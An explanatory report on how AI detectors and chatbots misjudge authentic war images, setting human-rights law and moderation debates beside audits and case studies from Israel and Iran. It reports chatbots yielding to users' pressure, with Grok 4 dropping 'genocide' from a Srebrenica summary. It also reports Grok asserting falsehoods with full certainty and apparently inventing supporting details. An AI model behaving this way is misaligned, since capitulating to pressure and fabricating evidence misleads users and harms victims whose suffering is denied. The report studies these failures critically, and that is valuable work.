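International law offers a standard independent of both sides. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of all kinds. Khan reads this as including false information. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes a three-part test.

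The legality requirement is that the rule must be public and precise enough for people to follow, and must not leave officials free to decide as they like. The rule must also serve a legitimate aim from a fixed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate, which means it must be able to achieve the aim, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and do no more harm than the aim can justify. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some of these protections, but only for a limited time and as far as the situation strictly requires.

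Protecting truth is not among the listed aims that can justify restricting expression. Khan concludes that falsity alone is never a sufficient ground. The Oversight Board applies the same principle to Meta, holding that preventing people from being misled is "not, in and of itself, a legitimate reason" for a restriction. A company needs to point to a further harm, such as violence that a fabricated report of an atrocity could provoke.

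Applying the test in the Haifa case, the Board accepted that Meta's rules on misinformation had a legitimate aim, because they seek to prevent imminent physical harm. It found that this video was unlikely to cause such harm, so removing it would have gone too far. Yet it also decided that Meta should have added a label warning of a high risk of deception by AI. That label needs some other justification if misleading people is not reason enough to restrict a post.

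A label could be defended as restricting nothing if the post stays up, but not if the label also reduces the post's reach, as a fact-checker's rating does and as some Board members wanted here. A more persuasive defence is that civilians under fire have their own right to information, which Khan calls a "survival right", so an accurate warning protects the rights of others. This defence depends on the label being correct, because a "fake" label on real footage of an attack damages the same right.

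Automated detectors also raise a difficulty under the legality requirement, because nobody can obey a rule against posting files that score above 0.8 on a secret model. The public rule therefore has to describe the forbidden content in terms people can follow, such as a ban on presenting fabricated footage as real. The score can serve only as evidence that a post breaks the rule.

Weak evidence also cannot justify a severe step. If only 15% of a detector's flags are right, as in the earlier example, deleting every flagged post seems disproportionate when the company could send the posts to a reviewer instead.

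### What companies owe in a war

The ICCPR binds states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply human-rights standards to companies. Under these principles, a company should adopt a human-rights policy, look for harm that its business may cause or contribute to (due diligence), prevent or reduce that harm, and provide a remedy when it occurs. The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal duties, but Meta has publicly committed itself to them. Khan found that companies seldom base their content rules on human-rights standards.

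In a war, due diligence should be "heightened" because the risk of grave abuses is greater. The UN's working group on business and human rights expects companies to examine their effect on the conflict as well as on people's rights. Khan adds that this work should begin before the fighting and continue after it, involve people who know the local languages, and cover the company's business model. For the operator of a disinformation detector, this would reasonably include testing the detector in advance on compressed footage and local dialects, and finding out whether one side is using false reports to get real evidence labelled as fake.

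Douek doubts that companies can do the weighing well. Platforms lack the doctrine on public order and public morals that courts have built up over many years, and they may confuse the public's interests with their own. The test can also produce different answers, as when members of the Oversight Board applied it to the same video and disagreed about whether Meta should have reduced the video's reach. But it forces a company to state its aim and explain why a milder measure would not be enough, which gives critics something definite to challenge.

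### Judging systems or judging posts

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop pandemic profiteering. Its automated systems then hindered volunteers sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Douek uses the episode to argue that judging a platform by individual mistakes makes little sense, because at this scale any rule will catch some legitimate posts and miss some harmful ones. People should instead ask how many errors of each kind a system makes and which kind is preferable.

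Douek contrasts this approach with an older one called "posts-as-trumps", in which the speaker's interest in a post nearly always wins. The newer approach relies on proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing the speaker's interest against the interests of others. Probability means accepting in advance that some decisions will be wrong and designing the system accordingly, which may lead to fewer errors than promising perfection.

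A company could abuse the argument that errors are unavoidable by applying it to every failure. In August 2020 Facebook left up a militia's event page that urged people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. Douek cites the case to show that nobody can tell bad luck from negligence without information about the whole system.

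Douek thinks some error rates are unacceptable. If a platform cannot moderate live video tolerably well, perhaps it should not offer live video so widely. By the same reasoning, a company whose detector does no better than chance on screenshots should not use it to label them.

Douek (2022) goes further in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, urging lawmakers to look beyond correcting individual errors to the decisions made before any single case arises. For a detector, these would include the choice of training data and threshold. European law has moved partly in this direction. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their moderation systems as a whole, because individual complaints miss many of the most important decisions.

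A detector's high average accuracy may not reassure a person whose real footage it labels "fake". In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori (2024) argues that people affected by automated moderation should get reasons they can understand, a case-by-case review by a human with real discretion, and a chance to be heard. Public authorities commonly have these duties, and Fischman-Afori would extend them to platforms because platforms now strike balances central to democracy.

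Klonick (2023) replies to Douek's later article in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, objecting that individual decisions are part of any system worth studying. Klonick argues that setting a focus on systems against a focus on individual decisions could undo procedural protections that advocates fought hard to win. Klonick also warns against Douek's proposal to have a government agency oversee the "quality" of moderation, a word that nobody has defined. This warning matters especially in wartime, because the agency would belong to a government that may support one side.

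The two positions are compatible on most practical points. Douek had already accepted in an earlier article that removing an account requires stronger safeguards than adding a link to a post. Each approach also catches failures that the other misses. Suppose a detector wrongly removes 1,500 posts and one author in ten appeals. Even a perfect appeals process would restore only 150 posts, and it might leave the faulty threshold in place. Changing the threshold would spare later users but would not restore the posts already removed. The detector's operator should therefore give wrongly silenced users a reason and a remedy, and also change the system so that it repeats the mistake less often.

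### Why accuracy and fair procedure are both necessary

Even a detector that never errs can be used illegitimately. If a platform's owner supports one candidate in an election and runs the detector only on the other candidate's posts, every label is true, but voters see only one campaign's fabrications exposed. Accuracy cannot make this legitimate, because the wrong lies in how the owner chose what to check. Secret rules create a related problem, because the people a flawless detector judges have only the owner's word that it is flawless.

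Fair procedure alone does not justify deleting posts. A company that chose which posts to delete by tossing a coin could announce this in advance, treat both armies alike and hear every appeal, and it would still have no justification for deleting anything. Real detectors are more accurate than a coin toss, but the same objection applies to any system whose error rate is too high for the penalty attached to it. If an appeal restores a genuine evacuation warning three days later, the process may have satisfied every procedural rule, but the people who needed the warning will have missed it.

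## What tests on known images, accounts and texts show

Judging whether a detector is accurate enough to justify a penalty requires knowing its error rate, which vendors rarely publish for wartime footage. Outsiders can estimate it by testing the detector on files whose origin they already know and counting the mistakes.

### Five image detectors and the Iran war

NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, ran a test of this kind in late April and early May 2026. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic pictures of the war between the United States and Iran from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They made two altered copies of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They asked the chatbot for a light edit to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background,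 and for a heavy edit to change the picture's meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear facility or a missile hitting a ship. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five commercial detectors, and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict that AI had made the image.

| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
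| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Overall, the tools wrongly flagged authentic images in ten of 75 checks, or 13%. NewsGuard's figures for Hive conflict. It reports that Hive caught nine of the 15 heavy edits, or 60%, but gives the detection rate as 73.33%, which would be 11.

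Hive and Sightengine flagged no authentic images but missed more heavy edits than the other detectors. Stricter thresholds for flagging an image would produce this pattern, but they don't explain all the differences, because AI or Not did better than ScamAI on both the authentic images and the heavy edits. On their websites, ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy and AI or Not advertises 98.9%. In the test, excluding the light edits, ScamAI classified 21 of 30 images correctly and AI or Not classified 29 correctly.

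Whether flagging a lightly edited photograph is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A newsroom checking whether a scene was real would count a flag on a photograph with AI-improved lighting as a false positive, because the picture still shows what happened. By that standard, AI or Not was wrong about 14 of 30 real scenes, and Hive and Sightengine were each wrong about four. A photo agency that forbids all AI editing would count the same flags as correct. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, defended such flags, saying that even a minor enhancement leaves traces of AI. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that the company's basic model is designed to detect fully generated or heavily edited images and that it has more advanced models for lighter edits. That doesn't explain why the basic model did not flag ten of the heavy edits, though some of these may have changed a picture's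 meaning by altering only a small part of it.

All three companies whose tools flagged authentic images at least partly blamed image quality. Ng said detectors generally need high resolution, and AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, cited low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, listed resizing, compression, odd lighting, high contrast and blur, and added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these. The vendors in effect concede that their tools are weakest on war photographs. NewsGuard's pictures came from professional outlets, so the tools would probably do worse on witnesses' footage.

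The five tools disagreed in 35 of the 45 cases. At least 25 of those cases involved edited images, because the tools flagged authentic images only ten times. Someone who tried all five would therefore usually find support for calling an image either authentic or edited.

Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools with much confidence. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of 16% to 68%, at the 95% confidence level. A tool with no errors could still have a rate of up to about 22%. If Hive wrongly flagged one authentic image in ten, it would still make no errors on 15 images about one time in five. Hive did give a score of 96.9% to an authentic video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. The overall figure of 13% depends on which five tools NewsGuard chose. NewsGuard sells ratings written by its own analysts, so it has a commercial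 interest in the audit's suggestion that human verification matters, although others could easily repeat the test.

### Larger collections of circulated images

*WildAIGC-Bench* gives much firmer error rates. Its researchers, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Politics and conflict were the largest category. The researchers used no detector to select the images, and they accepted a fake only if they had evidence of how it was made, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. They then compared 24 detectors of three types.

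| Type of detector | Average share of fakes caught | Average share of real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten purpose-built image detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Six multimodal models trained for forensic work | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models | 52% | 6% |

General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, did best. Among them, Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best overall result, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the real photographs as fake. The forensic model FakeVLM caught 67% of the fakes but also flagged half of the real photographs. More than a third of the fakes fooled at least three-quarters of the detectors, so using several tools would often not have helped.

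Detectors score much higher on older collections. One detector, PE-518, averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks but only 61% on this benchmark. Both figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs passed, so guessing would score 50%. Many earlier collections contain images straight from a generator, or work that people published to show what AI can do. Fakes in the news can be much subtler. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared.

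Some benchmarks also let detectors score well for the wrong reason. *Déjà VAE* reports a shortcut in the metadata of Chameleon, a widely used collection of realistic AI images, and finds that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images in circulation. A detector that exploits such a shortcut learns how the researchers stored their files, which does not help it assess a photograph from a war.

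The size of the images a detector works on also affects its errors. Detectors typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025), while pictures online can have several million pixels. Shrinking a photograph that far destroys fine detail. *WildAIGC-Bench* tested two versions of one detector with different input sizes. The version that took larger images caught only slightly more fakes, but it wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real photographs, compared with 8.6% for the other version.

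The chatbot models' success depended partly on clues outside the picture. The researchers tested 126 fakes both as posted and cropped to the image itself. GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% of the posted versions but only 34% of the cropped ones, presumably because cropping removed captions and visible marks. Anyone spreading a fake can crop it in the same way. Another model, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. In the first hours after an air strike, no model's training data can include what survived.

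These false positive rates may also understate the errors to expect in wartime, because the real photographs came from credited sources such as news organisations and archives. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) included a harder kind of real image, those that people had alleged were deepfakes. The test used 232 images and 173 videos, many of low resolution, from a database of mostly American political incidents. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of 75% on images and 74% on videos. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item, so guessing gives 50%.) Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but most detectors did markedly worse on video than on images. Carefully adjusting the threshold helped, though Lin and colleagues doubt that ordinary users have the expertise to do it.

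### Why a watermark reader errs differently

A real photograph can contain something like the traces that these detectors look for, but it should hardly ever contain a company's watermark by chance. A watermark reader can still make mistakes, because it is a neural network that scores each file, and its operator has to choose a threshold.

Gowal and colleagues make that decision with a set of calibration images that are known to have no watermark. Suppose there are *n* of these and *k* of them score at least as high as the new file. Then

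*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

is a measure of how surprising the new file's score would be if it had no watermark. If the system reports a hit only when *p* is at most 0.1%, then on average no more than one unmarked file in 1,000 will produce a false hit. This needs at least 999 calibration images, because *p* can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). The guarantee also assumes that new files resemble the calibration images, so an operator who expects badly compressed war footage should include some in the set. A second calculation measures how surprising the score would be for a marked file. By comparing the two, the system can decline to answer when the result is unclear.

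Google tested a version of SynthID that it offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, altering them in 30 common ways. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, the tool detected 99.98% of the watermarks, and 99.7% when the alterations were most severe. No statistical detector discussed above comes close. However, Google ran the test itself, and watermarks survive everyday alterations more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. A 0.1% false positive rate would also produce about 1,000 false hits in a million checks of unmarked files, and BriefTea's *Real or AI?* reports that Google receives a million verification requests a day.

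Watermarks have exposed fakes outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, a fake image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark that had survived screenshots on several platforms. Other companies' watermarks may be less durable. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of European public broadcasters, cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's public detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped.

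A detector can mislead even when it correctly finds a watermark. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the watermark on a picture of a supposedly struggling nurse, and its article *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP’s social media accounts is ‘fictional’* points out that the mark cannot show whether AI made the whole image or slightly edited a real one. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of an atrocity could therefore ask Gemini to brighten it, circulate the new copy and wait for others to discover the watermark. Gowal and colleagues worry about a related attack, in which someone forges a watermark on an image that Google's AI did not make or edit. They suggest also checking the image against a database of what the AI has produced. This would catch a forged watermark but not the brightened photograph, which would be in the database.

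### Google's contradictory answers

Until October 2026, members of the public who wanted to check for a SynthID watermark usually had to ask Gemini. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning". A wrong answer can therefore come from the watermark reader or the chatbot that reports the result.

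In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. A cabinet member had already posted a picture of the same scene in which she looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that when its journalists checked the White House version, Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. The Intercept published a story that relied on this answer. Hours later, Gemini called the picture "an authentic photograph". Less than an hour after that, it said SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first result and gave no explanation.

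The second answer looks like a chatbot error, because Gemini did not mention SynthID and described the crying woman as stoic. The first and third answers contradict each other about the watermark, so at least one was wrong, but either the watermark reader or the chatbot could have caused the error. The picture was certainly doctored, and the White House did not deny it, so the only uncertainty is whether Google's AI was involved.

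A later problem clearly came from the chatbot. In July 2026, for the Lead Stories analysis *Warning*, Schenk uploaded a real photograph and an AI-made one to the same Gemini chat and asked about each in turn. Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second. The same happened with videos and when the order was reversed. A real video could therefore get a false hit merely because a fake came before it. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's first result, because Gemini had given different answers about different files in that chat.

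*Novel Vulnerability Report* (Berg, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. Gemini attributed an authentic photograph to Google's AI, even though the file had Content Credentials recording how Berg, a German photographer, had edited it. Berg blames the sharp edges that professional editing software creates around a subject. He reported this single case himself, and his explanation draws partly on what Gemini wrote in the chat. A chatbot's account is not reliable evidence of why a separate tool produced a hit. Google's vulnerability reporting programme rejected his submission.

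Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this. A member of staff or a phone app might have made a small AI edit without their knowledge, so their denials do not prove that the images were untouched. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. During an election, a false watermark match may harm a politician more than a false result from an ordinary detector, because journalists rightly treat watermarks as stronger evidence.

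Google's public website, which is separate from the chatbot, now makes it easier to tell whether an error comes from the chatbot or the watermark reader. The watermark reader should give the same file the same score each time unless Google has changed the software, so answers that vary between chats suggest a chatbot error. If a false hit also appears on the website, the watermark reader is the likely source.

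### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people ask chatbots whether a picture or a claim is true, which is a broader question than whether a file has a watermark. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters sent a neutral question about each claim they were checking to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They did this shortly before publishing each fact-check, when the correct answer was not yet easy to find online. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors.

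Several of the 39 errors concerned the war with Iran. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok misidentified a fire in Saudi Arabia and another in Glasgow as scenes from Tel Aviv. Only two errors involved real footage that a chatbot labelled AI-generated, and both were about the same video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated that mistake even after Full Fact published its article.

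Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false, so their findings don't show that chatbots seldom call real footage fake. Full Fact also didn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. These are fair criticisms, since a model that cannot open a link may have to guess. Google made a similar complaint about the interface and said the models were out of date. When it repeated the questions on the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could presumably find Full Fact's articles. Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected their answers once those articles were online. Google's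 test is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have seen on the day a fake appeared.

Older tests found similar problems. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the AI summaries shown when people search with a picture were wrong about screenshots from at least ten misleading videos, some supposedly about Ukraine or Gaza. In an investigation by the news agency AFP, carried by RNZ (2025), Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine, although Google's own AI had made it.

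These failures are compatible with the good results for chatbot models in *WildAIGC-Bench*. Even the best of those models missed 40% of the fakes. The benchmark also tested only whether models could tell if AI had made or edited an image, whereas many of Full Fact's questions were about where and when someone had filmed a real scene.

The way a user asks can also change the answer. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations, each in 90 simulated conversations about armed conflicts. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 47%, but these measure framing, such as whether a model treated genocide denial as a respectable opinion, rather than factual error. When the simulated user pressed for "balance" about well-documented atrocities, five of the nine failed in at least 80% of those conversations. In one, Grok 4 agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title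 of a summary about Srebrenica, where international courts have ruled that genocide took place. One of the tested models also scored the conversations, which may have favoured it, although two peacebuilding practitioners had helped calibrate the scale. A partisan could press a chatbot in the same way and post only the final answer as an independent verdict.

### Detectors of bots and AI-written text

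Researchers have found similar weaknesses in tools that look for automated accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested Botometer, then a popular tool for scoring Twitter accounts. Over three months, they tracked its scores for 4,134 accounts known to be either bots or people. The tool misclassified many people as bots and many bots as people, and it did worse in German than in English. An account's score could also change enough over time to cross the threshold for being classed as a bot. Academic studies have used such scores to estimate how much of a political debate came from bots, so some of those estimates probably counted real citizens as bots.

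Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, later found a reason for the high accuracy reported for many bot detectors. A few simple rules did almost as well as sophisticated models on most of the standard datasets, because the bots and people in each dataset differed in obvious ways. Detectors trained on one dataset often failed on another. The same year, Twitter ended the free data access on which Botometer depended, and the tool could no longer score accounts from current activity. Studies of Botometer are therefore weak evidence about the bot detectors that platforms run today.

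Detectors of AI-written text have wrongly flagged human writing too, especially by people writing in a second language. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The tools treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Current detectors may do better, but they could still wrongly flag a war witness's account written in imperfect English.

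Text watermarks avoid that problem, but Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken SynthID's signal in text. The watermark also works less well on factual answers, where the model has less freedom to choose its words. An operation that translates one AI-written story into several languages could therefore unintentionally remove much of the evidence that AI wrote it.

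### From a test set to a platform

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, where nearly half of the images were fake, 97% of the images that Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged as fake really were. On a platform where 1% of images are fake, with the same error rates, only 28% of the flagged images would be fake.

Error rates in a real war or election would probably differ from those in the tests. The tests can include only items that someone has established to be real or fake, so they leave out fakes that nobody exposed and authentic footage that nobody could verify. These are probably the hardest cases, and they become more common during a blackout. The larger image tests also relied heavily on press photographs and material about American politics. None of the tests described here measured how well a misinformation classifier works on Palestinian, Iraqi or Sudanese Arabic.

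A platform may also use the same software differently. NewsGuard tested cheap versions of each tool with a threshold of 50%. A platform might pay for a better model, set the threshold at 95%, combine the score with user reports, or have a person review each flag. Any of these could change how many posts it wrongly labels.

Outsiders cannot upload known images to Meta's or TikTok's internal misinformation classifiers and read the scores. They could post the images from test accounts, but they would see only whether the platform labelled or removed them. If an image stayed up without a label, they could not tell whether the classifier had passed it, the classifier had never examined it, or the platform had quietly shown it to fewer people.

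## Authentic war images that detectors called fake

Public detectors are easier to observe than a platform's internal classifiers, because people who like a result often post a screenshot of it. In 2023 and 2026, commercial detectors flagged authentic material from the Israeli government, and the government's opponents cited the results as proof of a hoax. In a third case, people accused the Iranian side of faking pictures of a school attack, often after judging them by eye.

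### A burned child in Israel

Shortly after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli government's account on X posted a photograph of a small charred body, which it described as a baby Hamas had killed. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared the picture. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot showing that AI or Not, a free online detector, had classified the image as AI-generated. A 404 Media journalist uploaded the picture to the detector for the article *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* and got the same verdict.

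People spread the result to suggest that official Israeli accounts were posting AI-made propaganda. One post with a screenshot of the result drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023).

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI in the picture. A table leg and a screw had clean, straight lines, which image generators of the time often bent. The shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and what looked like a gurney were all consistent with a light from above. Farid's own classifiers rated the picture as real, and so did four other detectors that 404 Media tried.

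Anyone who saw only the screenshot therefore had a distorted view of the evidence. Suppose that the five public tools err independently and that each, like the example detector, catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic images. One flag and four passes then multiply the odds that the picture is fake by 18 × (10/95)⁴, or about 0.002, which is strong evidence that the picture is real. Actual tools share some of their errors, so the four passes are weaker evidence than this calculation implies, but they still outweigh the single flag unless the tools nearly always err together.

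Farid's analysis showed that the picture was probably taken with a camera, but he could not tell what it depicted or when it was taken. He said that only a coroner could identify the remains. No detector could settle the separate claim that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies, which the White House withdrew.

AI or Not later corrected itself on X, calling the result "inconclusive" because someone had compressed the picture and altered it to hide identifying details. It said it had refined its detector. If the tool had returned "inconclusive" at first, Hinkle would have had nothing to post. The tool passed another photograph of the same body from a different angle, so a careful user could have noticed a problem by uploading more pictures. The company's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told The New York Times that it had asked itself whether it was "causing more confusion, more chaos", but had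 decided to keep the service running.

Shapiro faced repeated accusations of spreading AI-made content, and the Israeli government lost credibility over a picture it had not fabricated. If the picture shows what Israel said it does, the dead child's family was harmed most, because they could see millions of people being told that the death was faked with AI.

### Graves in Minab

On 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of graves and wrote that they were for more than 160 girls. Some opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated.

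This accusation does not seem to have started with a detector. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, recalls people dismissing verified images of the Minab victims with "no forensic methodology, just vibes". They said the lighting was "too good" or the scene looked like a performance.

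Other people accepted that the picture was a photograph but said it was taken in another country. After an Indian opposition politician shared it, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports India's governing party, replied that it came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) found that the reply drew more than 600,000 views. A day later Jha made the same claim about a second photograph of the cemetery. He gave no evidence in either post. Jha was taking part in an argument between Indian parties, so people far from a war can also gain from discrediting its victims.

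Grok, the chatbot built into X, made a similar mistake about another picture, of the destruction at the school. Asked to verify it, Grok said it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Grok repeated this for hours and called news reports a hoax, while accepting unsupported messages from accounts that spread disinformation. Users then accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake.

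Alt News confirmed the location of the graves by matching a photograph of the site to a Google Maps image of the cemetery in Minab. This was better evidence than the picture's appearance on the Reuters website, because Reuters had credited it to Iranian sources, including the foreign ministry's media department. The match does not establish how many children died. Full Fact noted at the time that satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the school, but that independent media had been unable to verify the details.

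Authentic images were easy to doubt because fakes of the same tragedy were also circulating. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that Google's watermark reader identified as made by Google's AI. Full Fact traced a widely shared picture of the children's funeral to an account that admitted the picture was AI-generated. Detectors did well on such fakes. Dawn's *Viral photo of funeral for girls killed in Israeli strike* reports that one tool gave a fake funeral picture a 97% probability of being AI-made and that a second tool also flagged it as AI-made.

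People had formed this opinion by eye, so there was no company to correct it, and Jha had already repeated the Indonesia claim. Iran's government was somewhat embarrassed, but it has its own long record of dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. The parents in Minab had to prove that their children's graves were real. The flood of false content also affects investigators. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that it does not change his team's findings but "slows us down". Teams that preserve pictures for possible trials now have to show that an image is not synthetic, as well as where and when someone took it.

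### Netanyahu in a café

In the second week of the same war, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He gave a press conference on 12 March, and people pointed to a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. The apparent extra finger was part of his palm. On 15 March he posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands so viewers could count his fingers.

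Hive's detector rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues found that anti-Israel and pro-Iran users posted this result as proof that he was dead. Grok's answer to one user was "Yes, 100% sure—it's an advanced AI deepfake" (NDTV, 2026).

Grok gave two bad reasons. The first was that nobody had reported such an event, which proves little on the day an event happens. The second was that the original post described the video as the work of unreleased AI, but Netanyahu's post contained only a short line in Hebrew inviting people to watch. Grok either made up the description or took it from someone who was accusing him, in which case it used the accusation as evidence for itself.

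Several independent checks suggested that the video was real. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café from September 2025. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics alleged.

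The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the Netanyahu video to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights defenders with forensic specialists they could not otherwise reach. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that the Force passed the video to three independent teams, which used detectors for face swaps, mismatched lips, inconsistent pixels and unnatural movement. Some of these tools reacted to the edge of the coffee cup, and the specialists attributed this to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. All three teams concluded that the video was very likely authentic.

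They used software too, but they also checked why a tool had given its result and whether the other evidence supported it. This takes time and expertise that few people have, and it can still fail. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, which draws on the Force's cases, warns that long, realistic AI videos are outpacing detection. For the café video, the matching interior and the café's own pictures matter at least as much as the forensic reports, because they do not depend on a detection model.

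The most likely cause of Hive's mistake is the blurred background. Blachez and colleagues suspect a filter or light edit, while the teams consulted by WITNESS suggested that someone had filmed in portrait mode, a phone setting that blurs the background. Hive has not confirmed either explanation and did not answer two emails from NewsGuard. Neither Blachez and colleagues nor Chowdhury mentions a correction from Hive or X.

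Netanyahu lost credibility and had to keep producing evidence. When he posted a video of himself outdoors, X's Community Notes labeled it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. He then appeared with the American ambassador, and people began comparing the shape of his ears with how they looked in older pictures.

His own office had given people some reason for suspicion. In the first days of the war, his official account posted a video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. RTVE's fact-checkers found that the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated. Someone who remembered that video could reasonably ask whether AI had altered the next one, but it was much less reasonable to conclude that he was dead.

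### What kind of mistake each tool made

A false "AI-made" verdict, such as the one on the picture of the burned child, is a mistake about how a picture was made, and other detectors and forensic analysis can help correct it. Grok's answer about Kabul got the place and date wrong, which an AI-image detector could not have corrected. Fact-checkers can correct that kind of mistake by finding the earliest copy of the picture and matching landmarks, as Alt News did in the Minab case.

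When a chatbot gets a photograph's location wrong, people may also accuse whoever published it. After Grok wrongly placed a Gaza photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, users accused the French newspaper Libération, which had printed it, of manipulation. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reports that the news agency AFP then asked Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, which also placed the photograph in Yemen. A reader who consulted both chatbots could have mistaken the shared error for confirmation.

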